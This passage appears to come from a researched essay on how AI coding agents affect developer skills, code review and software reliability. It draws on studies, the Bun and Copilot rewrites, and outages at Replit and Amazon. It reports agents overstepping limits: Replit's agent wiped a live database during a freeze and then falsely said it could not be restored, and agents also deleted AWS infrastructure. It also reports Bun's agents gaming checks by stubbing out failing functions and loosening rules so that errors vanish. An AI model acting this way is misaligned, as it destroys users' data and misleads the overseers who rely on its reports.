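Interest rates make almost no difference in this test. The gap also kept widening after rates stopped rising and began to fall. However, the researchers' measure of sensitivity to rates comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how higher rates affected software companies.

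A correction after pandemic hiring explains part of the decline. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. By late 2022, the fall had erased the earlier rise. A correction alone should have ended there, but the decline continued for more than three years.

Education is the hardest explanation to assess. Controlling for education halves the gap, and after controlling for all three factors, the remaining gap could be due to chance. If young graduates are struggling for some unrelated reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller estimate is better. But AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that people learn from textbooks, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's effect.

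Brynjolfsson and colleagues also repeated the analysis without computer occupations, and the gap hardly changed. This is good evidence that a slump in technology hiring did not cause the wider pattern, but the test leaves out developers, so it can't show what happened to them. Interest rates, the end of the pandemic boom and a 2022 tax change that stopped companies from deducting software development costs immediately could all have reduced developer hiring, even if AI explains the gap elsewhere. Older workers did better, but that doesn't rule out these causes, since a company that wants fewer developers often stops hiring new ones first.

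The ADP payroll records also overrepresent large firms. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs was 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 points in a national census survey. The results were much closer for professional, information and financial services, where the gap was 23.1 points in the ADP data and 21.3 in the survey. Some young developers may have joined small startups that the payroll sample misses.

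The study is therefore strong evidence that fewer young people are getting jobs at the firms it sampled, but weaker evidence that AI is the reason. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive, not causal.

The future supply of reviewers depends less on what caused the decline in junior hiring than on whether it lasts. Suppose companies hire 1,000 juniors and half eventually become good reviewers. If companies hire only 800, there will be 400 good reviewers instead of 500. If AI also reduces the share who learn to review well from 50% to 40%, there will be 320. These numbers are invented, and payroll data can help estimate only the number hired. Fewer junior jobs don't prove that today's juniors are less able, since employers who hire fewer people may choose more capable ones.

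### What developers say about their skills

Many developers believe that AI is weakening their skills or their colleagues'. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development*, Jahan, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 137 software professionals in Bangladesh in June and interviewed 20 of them in September. The survey asked respondents to choose from a list the problems involving people that they had experienced with AI-generated code. Over-dependence on AI tools was chosen by 73.7%, and skill degradation or reduced problem-solving by 64.2%.

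About 96% of the same respondents said AI had helped them learn new concepts or technologies, so at least 60% of all respondents must have reported both a learning benefit and a loss of skill. The same developer may pick up a new framework quickly while getting worse at debugging without help. The question about problems also didn't specify whose skills had declined, so some respondents may have been thinking of colleagues.

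Offering a list probably raised the numbers too. When Jahan and colleagues asked for an example of AI causing trouble in a project, 16 of the 109 people who gave a usable answer (15%) described over-reliance. People could describe any kind of problem, so the answers aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that most developers don't think of over-reliance first.

None of these answers measures skill. A developer who feels rusty may only be slower at recalling syntax, and one who can no longer spot a bad design may not notice the loss. Jahan and colleagues state that their results do not establish a measurable change in ability. The experiments that tested people without AI found losses after single sessions but no clear average loss over whole courses.

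In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (Mali, Leinonen and Edwards, 2026), 48 programmers rated how they work with and without AI. They reported that with AI they less often used a debugger, broke problems into parts or discussed technical questions with colleagues. Those with at least five years' experience perceived larger changes than newer programmers did. This could mean that AI has changed experienced developers' work more, or that newer developers have little experience of working without it. The activities the programmers reported doing less include debugging, which, according to Shen and Tamkin, teaches people to find faults.

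### Who checks the code

In Jahan and colleagues' survey, 89.8% of respondents said they always or often verify AI-generated code before using it. Manual review was the most common method (78.1%), while 46% ran automated tests. These answers are hard to reconcile with some of the behaviour researchers have observed. After the fault-finding experiment, for example, many participants admitted to superficial checking.

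The interviews show how developers can intend to verify code and still not check it fully. One developer had generated about 65,000 lines in five days and, after two weeks of review, still hadn't opened all the files. Another had built a project with unfamiliar technology and could check that it behaved correctly, but not whether the code was sound. Both might truthfully say that they verify AI's work. Sixteen of the 20 interviewees reported difficulty finding out why AI-generated code had been written as it was.

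*From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) examined whether experience changes how people check code. It surveyed 162 people who practise "vibe coding", or describing software to an AI and judging the result mainly by running it. The sample had equal numbers of non-developers, novices and professionals. All three groups had similar opinions of the code's quality, including that it can look right even when it has deeper problems.

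Professionals and non-developers differed more in how they handled AI code than in how they perceived it. About 45% of professionals said they always check AI code before using it, and the only people who said they never do were non-developers. Non-developers were also more likely than professionals to ask the AI to try again instead of debugging, and to give up because they couldn't understand the code. Fawzy and colleagues call this a gap between perception and action.

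The groups differed clearly on only two of seven statements about checking, and gave similar answers about whether they test or review code carefully. Novices and professionals did not differ clearly on any of the seven. The study is therefore better evidence about people who never learned to program than about junior developers.

The survey's most useful result is that the three experience labels no longer predicted how people checked code once the researchers controlled for AI use and weekly hours of coding without AI. People who spent more time coding without AI checked more often and were less likely to ask for another attempt instead of debugging. Practice without AI may build the ability to check code, or at least the habit. But people who like to understand their code may also choose to code more without AI and check more often, and the survey didn't test whether anyone's checks found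 a fault.

### How seniors spot code that a junior does not understand

Senior engineers can learn more about juniors' skills by reviewing their work than from a questionnaire. In *From Junior to Senior* (Feng, Yun and Wang, 2026), ten juniors with at most a year's experience spent up to 30 minutes fixing a web application with three hidden bugs, using the coding agent Cursor. Five senior engineers then reviewed the juniors' code, their written explanations and all their prompts to the agent. Another five seniors had helped design the task.

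The seniors described several signs that a junior doesn't understand a change. One is code for things nobody needs yet, which a lead engineer with 25 years' experience now takes as a sign that AI wrote it. Another is a single pull request that changes far too much. One senior said he routinely gets messages from juniors reporting that something is broken, without a theory of why. Another sign appeared in the prompt histories, where a junior kept asking the agent for new fixes without reading the previous ones.

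A change can also pass its checks for the wrong reason. Suppose the online shop's price function should accept only numbers, but the agent's new code passes it text and the programming language reports an error. If the agent is told to fix the error, it may loosen the rule so that the function accepts anything. The error message disappears, but the function still receives text. One senior developer warned that agents readily do this and that a novice might accept the change.

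One senior asks juniors why they chose an approach and what they expect to happen next, to find out what they understand. Juniors also learn from these questions because they have to work out the answers. But asking them takes time, and seniors have less time for each change when juniors produce more code. One senior said that a tired reviewer may stop following everything in a review, or may trust a junior and let through code they should have stopped. A junior said her seniors were usually too busy for thorough reviews and had to trust that she had tested her work.

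Three of the juniors said they would feel uneasy having AI write code they didn't understand. One said, "It has my name on it, but I have no idea why it works". Six of the ten rated their ability to code without AI lower after the task than before. This is a change in confidence, since half an hour with an agent can hardly have made them worse programmers. The task may have made their self-assessments more accurate.

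Juniors who worked in a way that seems good for learning didn't always finish the task. One who was unfamiliar with the technology asked mostly conceptual questions and fixed none of the three bugs in 30 minutes. Another fixed all three with the agent's help, then asked how the fixes worked and took notes. A workplace that judges juniors by finished tasks would reward the second approach equally with or without the notes.

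Some seniors expected AI to help juniors develop, because juniors can now get answers to basic questions at any time and can make mistakes and learn from them sooner. The juniors still asked colleagues to explain reasons that nobody had written down. The study had only 20 participants, recruited partly through personal contacts, so it can explain how juniors' weaknesses go unnoticed but not how often this happens.

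### Mentoring in Google Summer of Code

Open-source projects face the same problem with people they have never met. Google Summer of Code pays newcomers to work on these projects under a mentor, and some later become mentors themselves. *Mentorship, Interrupted* (Xing, Feng and colleagues, 2026) draws on the mentors' private mailing list from November 2022 to March 2026 and on interviews with 15 mentors and administrators.

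Mentors used to judge applicants by their proposals and small trial contributions, but AI has made both much less informative. One mentor received proposals that contained the chatbot's line "here is the proposal you asked for". Another accepted an applicant whose proposal looked correct, then found that the person couldn't use Git, the standard tool for recording changes to code. A third asked contributors why they had made a change and received AI-generated answers.

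Some organisations now ask applicants to write code during a video call, or judge them by months of earlier contributions. Both methods take more of the mentors' time, and so does reviewing the work that follows. One mentor said contributors expected him to review pull requests of 5,000 lines within two days. Another said that when someone disclosed using AI, he ran extra tests and spent perhaps 20% to 30% longer on the review. One organisation left the program because it couldn't handle the extra work.

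A project's rules affect whether anyone also learns from this time. A ban on AI-written code requires mentors to tell whether AI wrote a contribution, which they found close to impossible. A rule that contributors must understand their code is easier to check, because the mentor can ask them to explain it. If a contributor can't, the conversation shows what they still need to learn. This works best in a live discussion, since contributors may use a chatbot to answer written questions.

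AI also saved mentors time. Some used it to prepare introductory material, summarise pull requests or make a first pass through the code, though one found that it caught syntax problems but missed mistakes specific to the project. Xing and colleagues interviewed no newcomers, so the study's findings about their learning are the mentors' opinions. Mentors with bad experiences may also have written more on the mailing list. Still, an organisation's departure removes training places, whatever its newcomers had been learning.

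### What teams report about failures

Teams should notice more failures if weaker understanding and tired reviewers are letting more faults through. DORA, a research program at Google Cloud, surveys software professionals about this every year. In its 2024 report, DORA estimated that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5% fall in delivery throughput, which reflects how quickly and how often teams release changes, and a 7.2% fall in delivery stability. In the 2025 report, based on nearly 5,000 responses, AI adoption was associated with higher throughput but still lower stability.

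DORA measures stability by how often a release causes a failure that needs immediate repair, and how often a team has to make an unplanned release to fix a bug that users have encountered. These figures are respondents' estimates, not data from company systems, and respondents also report how much they use AI. Someone who finds work more chaotic since AI arrived may overestimate failures, and teams already under pressure may adopt AI faster.

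DORA's finding of lower stability and Google's internal records, in which developers reverted AI-written C++ changes slightly less often than human ones, can both be right because DORA asks about releases, which can contain many changes. If each human-written change has a 2% chance of causing a failure, a release with ten of them has a 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, chance of failing. If AI lowers the risk of each change to 1.8% but the team puts 20 changes in a release, that chance rises to about 30%. DORA's 2024 report also suggested larger batches of changes as an explanation for the lower stability. Its respondents don't report which change caused each failure, so the survey can't separate the effect of larger releases from that of worse code or weaker review.

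## Case reports: large rewrites and production failures

DORA's respondents report how often releases fail, but not what went wrong in each case, which accounts of single projects can show. In the best-documented successes of 2026, agents rewrote large working programs in another programming language. The best-known failures happened on live systems, where an agent deleted something or a faulty change reached customers.

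Software companies used to avoid rewrites. In *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, Engineer's Codex (2026) recalls Joel Spolsky's warning from 2000 that rewriting from scratch is the worst strategic mistake a software company can make. A team could spend a year writing code that, at best, did the same as the old code. Agents have made the new code much easier to write, but someone still has to check whether it does the same as the old code.

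### Eleven days to translate Bun

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code and has over 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote the first version himself in a year, before language models could help. He used Zig, a language in which the programmer has to release each block of memory explicitly. If the code never releases a block, the program slowly uses up the computer's memory, and if it releases the same block twice, the program may crash. Bun kept having such memory bugs, many of which the compiler for another language, Rust, would reject.

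Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how Claude translated all 535,496 lines of Bun into Rust in 11 days in May. He isn't neutral, since Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and he used a pre-release version of its Claude Fable 5, but he is unusually open about what went wrong.

Sumner began by discussing with Claude for three hours how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Agents then went through every data field in the codebase and recorded in a table how long its memory had to last. After a trial on three files, Sumner started on all 1,448, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. One copy translated a file, two others looked for faults, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewing copies saw only the changed code, without the first copy's reasoning, and were instructed to assume the code was wrong.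 One fault they caught was in code that compiled and looked plausible but would have released the same memory twice.

When the agents had translated everything, none of it worked. They sorted out which parts depended on which, and the compiler then listed about 16,000 errors. The agents worked through them, then got simple commands to run, and finally the tests.

This plan avoided much of what agents had found hard in the benchmarks. Every new file had an old one to copy, the guide stated the conventions, and the compiler flagged many of the connections agents had missed.

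### A million checks and one supervisor

Bun's tests are in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on both the Zig and the Rust versions. On Linux they make almost 1.4 million checks. In the first full run, 972 test files failed, and two days later only 23 still did. The agents could see which tests had failed and try again, which also helped greatly in StaminaBench. The agents had not deleted or skipped any tests, and Sumner merged the Rust version only after confirming that the tests were really running and that every one passed on all six platforms.

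Sumner had reason to check, because when he asked the agents to get the code to compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. They also wrote long comments to defend doubtful workarounds. He told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. A few hours later both habits had stopped.

He spent most of his time reading the agents' output for signs of trouble and changing their instructions instead of repairing the code by hand. Nobody could have read all the code, which at the peak grew by about 1,300 lines a minute. He compared many passages with the Zig originals and checked that the reviewing copies were catching real differences.

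To do that, Sumner had to know the old code very well. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley, the creator of Zig, recalls that five years ago Sumner jumped into problems he was not yet equipped to solve, with mediocre results, but learned a great deal. If Kelley is right, the supervisor of this rewrite got his skill from the kind of practice that juniors may now be losing.

### What the tests missed

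By July 8, eight weeks after the merge, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, or faults in things that had worked before. The team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently, as in this simplified line:

```
debug_assert!(add_file(file) == expected);
```

A single line of code can add a file and check that the result is as expected. In Zig, such a line adds the file every time. Rust leaves the whole line out of the version that users receive, so that version never adds the file. In Bun, a line like this broke live updating for some web pages during development, although it worked in the version Bun's own developers used.

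Another fault came from a temporary value that was never replaced. An agent had used 64 where the original could use 2,048, with a comment saying that the real value would follow. As a result, the number of long filenames Bun could handle fell from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Some real projects exceeded that limit, but the tests contained no project that large.

Nineteen faults is a small number for a change that added a million lines, but it covers only those found while the new version was still a preview. The preview had many users, because Claude Code had run on it since June. Willison confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in his own copy of Claude Code. The new version also fixes 128 bugs in the old one, so users have probably gained overall, though some of those fixes came from work done after the translation.

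The AI use would have cost about $165,000 at list prices, and Sumner estimates that the work would have taken three engineers a year. He kept the translation literal so that people who knew the Zig code could maintain the Rust code. This matters in practice because a team that can't read its own code would be stuck if it lost access to its AI model. Gergely reports in *The Pulse* that US export controls made Fable unavailable for a time after the rewrite.

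### Rebuilding Copilot piece by piece

GitHub was more cautious when it used Copilot to rewrite in Rust the software that runs its Copilot agent's sessions, tools and calls to AI models. In his first-hand account, *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) writes that a rewrite this size was unaffordable before agents. The project produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about 14.5 weeks, for roughly $120,000 in AI use. GitHub advertised it as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, calls that true only in a narrow sense, because Toub led the project but teammates reviewed the work and connected the new code to other software.

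Sumner had replaced everything at once, since an incremental rewrite needs temporary code to join the old and new parts. GitHub chose an incremental rewrite despite this. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), the team used a bridge that lets Rust and the old JavaScript-based code call each other, and kept releasing Copilot to users throughout. With such a bridge, a team can replace one part while the rest of the program stays the same, so if something then breaks, the new part is the first place to look.

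Automated tests and human reviewers checked the work, which arrived in 128 pull requests averaging at least 6,000 lines each, about a hundred times the median at the company that ordered twice the output. One person would have had to get through almost 1,400 lines an hour for all 14.5 weeks to read all the code, and Jovanović notes that no human read all of it. So in both rewrites, people read only part of the code and relied on tests for the rest. GitHub's claim that the port retained code quality is a slogan, not a count of faults, so Bun's list is better evidence of what a rewrite can break.

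### Using the old program as the test

Few programs have tests as thorough as Bun's. Osmani (2026) points out in *Brownfield Agentic Engineering* that the code in an old codebase no longer fully describes how the system behaves, and that other teams depend on expectations nobody recorded in the code. Tests written from the code will miss those expectations.

Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) reports that Claude took about a week to write a first Rust version of the core of the service that customers' programs use to reach Claude. Establishing that it matched the old service was harder, because customers often rely on quirks that no test covers. Anthropic therefore used the running Python version as the reference, and teams of agents tracked down and fixed the differences.

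The online shop could do the same if it rewrote its price software. It could send each order to both versions, show customers only the old version's answer and record every difference between the two. If the new version miscalculated refunds on discounted orders, the first such refund would expose the fault even if nobody had thought to test for it, and the customer would not receive the wrong amount.

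The method can't find faults in situations that no customer has yet created, and it treats the old program's mistakes as correct. For example, Bun's translation copied an old off-by-one error, which became a visible crash in Rust.

### A database deleted during a freeze

There was no such reference in the failure at Replit, a company whose agent builds and runs applications for people who may not program. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with the agent and posting about it daily. He had declared a freeze, meaning that nothing was to change without his permission. The agent nevertheless ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It then told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and the restore worked.

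Neither side disputes that the agent did this. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. It is less clear why the agent ran the command. The agent wrote afterwards that it had panicked, and many news reports repeated this, but a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, as Leith's study of Claude suggests.

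The model ignored the freeze and then gave false advice about the restore. The first error caused data loss because the agent had excessive permissions. It could change the live database while it was still developing the application, and the freeze existed only as a sentence in a chat. Masad's first remedy was to separate the development database from the live one automatically, so that a similar command would destroy only test data.

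Code review could not have helped, because the agent acted directly and submitted nothing for review. Expertise might have helped, since an experienced developer would probably have asked at the start whether the two databases were separate, and would have tested the backups before relying on them. But Replit sells its product to people who don't know to ask, so the safeguard had to be built into the product.

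### What happened at Amazon

The Amazon reports are harder to assess, because the company disputes much of them and they mix two parts of its business. The first incident was at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies. *Amazon's AI Coding Tool Botched Infrastructure Changes, Triggering Major Outage* (2026) reports that AWS had a 13-hour outage in December 2025 after Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted and recreated part of the infrastructure. Amazon said the outage affected only one service in one region, and it blamed misconfigured permissions. Tessl quotes the company as calling it "user error, not AI error".

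Both descriptions can be true, since the agent took a destructive step and someone had given it enough access to do so. An engineer with the same access could have made the same mistake, which supports Amazon's view that access was the root of the problem. But access alone doesn't explain why the agent deleted anything. As at Replit, nothing made the agent stop for approval before it destroyed part of a live system.

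The second incident hit Amazon's retail business in March 2026, when its website and shopping app went down for nearly six hours and customers could not complete purchases or see prices. The Financial Times report *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* says the company attributed the outage to an erroneous "software code deployment". A briefing note for a meeting of engineers described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each affected many systems. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) adds that the note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among other factors and mentioned new uses of AI that lacked established safeguards.

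In the note, Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, also reportedly wrote that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve any AI-assisted change. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* and articles in other outlets reported this new rule as fact.

Amazon disputes most of this. It told Fortune (2026) that only one of the incidents under discussion was related to AI, that none involved AI-written code, and that no such approval rule exists.

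Wording may explain part of the conflict. An engineer who asks a model for advice and then types the change himself has made an AI-assisted change without any AI-written code. This distinction could explain the one incident Amazon admits to. It doesn't explain how one incident became a trend, or why a rule that a senior executive reportedly announced does not exist. The company may have dropped or narrowed the rule after the note went out, or the note may have described it imprecisely.

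The public evidence therefore shows that there was a six-hour outage and a faulty deployment, and that someone preparing the meeting considered AI-assisted changes a contributing factor in recent incidents. It does not show that AI caused the outage. Regardless of who or what wrote the faulty change, the checks failed to stop it before release or limit the damage afterwards. A common way to limit such damage is to release a change to a small share of customers first and withdraw it if their orders start to fail.

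Missing expertise is another possible cause. Tessl, which sells tools for coding agents, notes that Amazon had cut around 30,000 corporate jobs in two rounds, with engineers heavily affected. Some of those engineers may have known which systems a risky change would affect, but nobody has shown that losing them contributed to the outage. If it did, a rule that sends more changes to the remaining senior engineers would add work for a group the company had just cut.

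### A similar mistake with different consequences

Bun's agents also took destructive steps, so the difference between the rewrites and the failures probably isn't just that the rewrites had better agents. About two minutes into the full translation, one copy of Claude ran a command that sets unsaved changes aside and another ran one that discards them, disrupting each other's work. The damage was slight because they were working on a separate copy of the code and had only just started. Sumner stopped them, banned the commands and resumed.

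That ban was only an instruction, like Lemkin's freeze. When some of Bun's tests threatened to exhaust the machine's resources, Sumner decided he needed "stronger isolation than 'please'" and had the operating system enforce limits on memory and processor use. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times. Customers didn't notice the crashes because none depended on the machine.

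The lack of a reference doesn't explain the deletions at Replit and AWS. Even perfect tests only check code, and these agents did damage by running commands on live systems. Neither company had a barrier between the agent and the systems customers used. Expert supervision doesn't cleanly distinguish the large rewrites from the deletions either. Lemkin was not a professional developer, but AWS employs many, and its own engineers had set the permissions. The models differed too, as Replit's agent ran on models almost a year older than the one that translated Bun.

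Only the March outage began with a code change, so it is the only one of the three failures where comparison with the previous version might have helped. If the change was not supposed to affect prices or checkout, a comparison would have shown that it did.

Most everyday programming falls between these cases, because a new feature is supposed to change what the program does. When the shop's developer rounds prices to whole cents, the old program's unrounded prices are no longer right, but the program is still useful as a partial reference. The developer could run last year's orders through both versions and list every difference. Displayed prices should move by less than a cent, and a refund that moved by a dollar would stand out. But the developer needs to know how refunds ought to work to decide which differences the shop wants.

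### Why the cases give no failure rate

People heard about these two successful rewrites and three failures because of how they turned out, so the 60% failure rate among them is not a reliable estimate for AI projects in general. Suppose every company that completes a large rewrite writes about it, and every company that gives up keeps quiet. The public would read the same 90 success stories whether 100 companies had tried or 1,000, although the success rate would be 90% in the first case and 9% in the second.

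Bun's rewrite could easily have failed without anyone reporting it. Sumner didn't expect the translation to work and planned to spend only a week testing it. Those who publish successes also often have something to sell, as Anthropic and GitHub do. Engineer's Codex lists further rewrites at Shopify, X and Discord, but Shopify and Discord had only announced work still under way, so theirs can't yet count as successes.

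Failures become public for different reasons. A six-hour outage at one of the world's largest retailers makes the news whatever caused it, while a small company that loses a day's data because of an AI agent may tell only its customers. Reporters also have more reason to write about an outage if AI may have been involved. Developers now make so many changes every week that a few publicised disasters could occur whether the failure rate was very low or worryingly high.

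## Whether automated checks can replace skilled reviewers

In the rewrites of Bun and Copilot's runtime, people read only part of the new code and relied on tests and AI reviewers for much of the rest. If that worked everywhere, it would hardly matter whether juniors could judge code, because nobody would need to read it.

Dash (2026) recalls in *Coding agents as the new compilers* that programmers used to check the low-level assembly code produced by their compilers, which translate programs into instructions a machine can run. They gradually learned to trust the compiler and stopped checking, and very few new programmers learned assembly at all. That was never-skilling across a whole profession, and it did little harm. Dash thinks people may also stop inspecting source code and write specifications and tests instead. One team at the software company StrongDM already works like this. Its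 rules, which McCarthy (2026) sets out in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, include "Code must not be reviewed by humans".

### What a compiler guarantees

The usual reply is that compilers and models do different jobs. The security firm Trail of Bits argues in *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) that a compiler has to preserve the defined meaning of a program, while a model asked to "fix the authentication bug" has to guess which bug the user means and what would count as fixing it.

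The firm's example is a bug report about its own tool for detecting copied code. When the tool crashed, Claude blamed a complicated function and rewrote it. The rewrite stopped the crash, but the tool no longer produced any output. The real cause was two files whose names differed only in capitalisation, which a Mac normally treats as the same name. The engineer who reviewed the change had written the original function and knew it was safe. But the tool's existing tests also failed on Claude's version, so the case supports running tests as much as it supports human review.

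Trail of Bits also objects that a model can give different answers to the same request. This seems less important, because a model that always made the same wrong guess would be no safer, and varying answers would do no harm if some check rejected all the wrong ones.

Defenders of the compiler analogy answer that models are improving fast and can provide that check by reviewing one another's code. Osmani (2026) writes in *The Code Nobody Reads* that he once advised developers to review every generated line. He now thinks that every change needs some review and a person responsible for the decision to ship it, but that agents can do some of the reading.

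### How many faults AI reviewers find

The largest recent test is *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected known bugs, traced each to the pull request that introduced it, and asked agents to review that pull request without telling them it contained a bug. An agent succeeded if one of its first five comments identified the bug. The benchmark has 1,000 tasks from open-source projects and 800 from one large company's private code.

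| Open-source bugs | Found by the best agent |
|---|---|
| Human reviewers had caught them before the merge | 79.6% |
| People discovered them only after the merge | 64.2% |
| Both groups together | 71.9% |

The best agent on the benchmark used Claude Opus 5, and an average review cost about $3 and took ten minutes. Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, had found 47.7% of the bugs. Human reviewers score 50% only because the researchers drew half of the bugs from those that reviewers had caught, so the benchmark can't show whether agents or people are better reviewers.

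The 64.2% figure is the most useful because it covers bugs that human reviewers missed. If an agent caught that share of all escaping defects, a team could merge 2.8 times as many changes (1 / 0.358) without more defects reaching users. That would nearly offset the tripling of pull requests at the company that ordered twice the output. But this calculation assumes that developers act on every correct comment, and that the bugs people eventually found are typical of those that escape, when the best-hidden ones may still be undiscovered.

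The models performed up to 25.5% worse on the company's private code than on the open-source projects. The company's repositories averaged more than 100,000 source files, compared with 3,000 in the open-source projects. A reviewer could see the bug from the changed lines alone in only 22.8% of the company's cases, compared with 46.1% of the open-source cases. This difference in visibility explains about a fifth of the performance gap. The models' training data may also have included fixes for some of the open-source bugs.

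When the agents missed a bug, they had usually opened the right file. The six leading models opened the faulty file in 95.6% of reviews but identified the bug in only 56.2%. In the tests of coding agents, too, agents often opened relevant code without using it. Review agents also rarely ran the code, and they sometimes trusted what its author had written about it. In one task, a condition did not do what a comment and the pull request's description said it was meant to do, but every model approved it.

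*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower scores, with the best systems finding about a third of known defects. It tested older models, such as GPT-5.2, in simpler agent programs, and used only bugs that had been missed in the original review. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found only 8.1% of the known defects, although the models that judged its comments rated 78% of them useful. A team that chose a reviewer by how useful its comments seemed could end up with one that misses most bugs.

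### False alarms

Finding more bugs is worth less if developers have to sort through many false alarms. Yang and colleagues did not count false alarms. Opus 5 made about six comments per review, but the benchmark checks for only one known bug, so the other comments may have been useful or wrong. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) found that models tend to criticise correct code, and that more elaborate instructions can make this worse.

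*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when a model revises code based on its own review. One model wrote a solution to each of 116 programming-contest problems. Either the same model or a second one then read each solution without running it and returned a final version.

| Author | Solved without review | After review by Claude Opus 4.7 | After review by GPT-5.5 |
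|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude and GPT-5.5 each repaired three wrong solutions when they reviewed Claude's work, but GPT-5.5 broke thirteen correct ones and Claude broke three. Ordinary tests would probably have exposed many of the broken solutions. The experiment used contest problems, which state exactly what the program must do, so the reviewers did not have to do the guessing that Trail of Bits worries about.

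AI comments can also affect the human reviewers who read them. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers who received AI-written reviews found a larger number of minor problems but no additional serious ones, and did not save time.

### Whether a second model has the same blind spots

Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of defects. If their mistakes are independent, only 9% of defects get past both (0.3 × 0.3). If they miss the same defects, 30% get through and the second reviewer adds nothing. Two copies of one model might miss mostly the same defects. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey in which 47% of 377 engineers and engineering leaders said their organisations had coding agents review the code those agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sells a separate AI reviewer, sponsored the survey.

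Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of Claude's work, a third of which were code and the rest tutorials and presentation scripts. Two separate Claude reviews both caught 52.2% of the errors that either one found. The overlap between Claude and other models was 37% to 46%. Two Claude reviews together found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one Claude review and one by another model together found 56.7%.

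This suggests that Claude's reviews share some blind spots, though far from all. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest of the other models, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than from mixing models. Song also could not verify the records of most of the Claude reviews.

The Claude Code team at Anthropic relies heavily on Claude to review code that Claude wrote. Osmani, Lunt and Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, write that the team aims to minimize human review time without increasing reverts or incidents. Several agents look for bugs in each change, and other agents vote on whether each finding is real. According to paddo (2026), in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the team's merged pull requests more than doubled from June to September, while the share it reverted fell by over 40%. If merges had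 exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the number of reverts would still have risen by 20%.

The blogger paddo objects that the process uses no model other than Claude. In his logs, a second model reviewed 51 changes that Claude had already passed and found a serious bug in 29. The logs come from one developer, and another review by Claude might have found some of the same bugs.

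An AI reviewer that falls short of a careful human is still worth having if it improves on the review a change would otherwise get, which is often slight. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that only 16% of the company's pull requests received substantive comments before it introduced its AI reviewer, and that 54% do now. The reviewer can't approve changes, and in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton writes that engineers are still responsible for final approval. But their approval may become a weaker check, because the Claude Code team says that nobody keeps a complete mental model of its codebase, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). In effect, the team is accepting some cognitive debt on the assumption that its checks will make up for it.

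Open-source developers have not clearly made the shift from checking to trusting that Dash describes. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that in mid-2025, over half of AI agents' merged pull requests on GitHub had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen towards 14%, the usual level for human pull requests. However, whether agents' changes get more or less independent review than human ones depends on whether the developer who assigned the task counts as a reviewer.

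### Rules that the code does not reveal

A model reviewing another model's code can't check it against a rule that neither model knows. Zietsman (2026) tested this by planting one fault in each of several short Python functions and asking models to review them without a specification. The models caught some faults every time and never caught others.

One function works out how much of a yearly insurance premium a customer owes after cancelling. The rule is to divide by the actual number of days in the year, but the faulty code always divides by 365. Suppose the premium is $1,200 and the customer cancels after 183 days of a leap year:

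- Correct: $1,200 × 183 / 366 = $600.00
- Faulty: $1,200 × 183 / 365 = $601.64

Claude caught this fault in all five attempts. It didn't need to know the insurer's rule, because programmers widely recognise a fixed 365 as a likely mistake. But if the insurer's contracts counted every month as 30 days, nothing in the code would reveal that.

Another function estimated an interest rate between two known ones by drawing a straight line, where bond traders conventionally use a logarithmic method. Claude missed this fault in all five attempts. The code was a good example of straight-line estimation, and each time Claude raised a different concern. In a later experiment, four models each reviewed a function that broke a rule of medical coding five times, and none of the 20 reviews found the fault. On a function that swapped the fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft, Claude defended the wrong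 values as the official rule in every attempt, while Gemini caught the fault every time.

These experiments are small, with only five functions in each. Claude proposed the design and a Claude agent carried it out, so a model helped design its own test. For comparison, Zietsman ran scenarios, which are automated tests that specify a situation and the required result. The scenarios caught every fault, but they were written for faults whose location was already known, so this result is weak evidence of how well a team's scenarios would work in practice.

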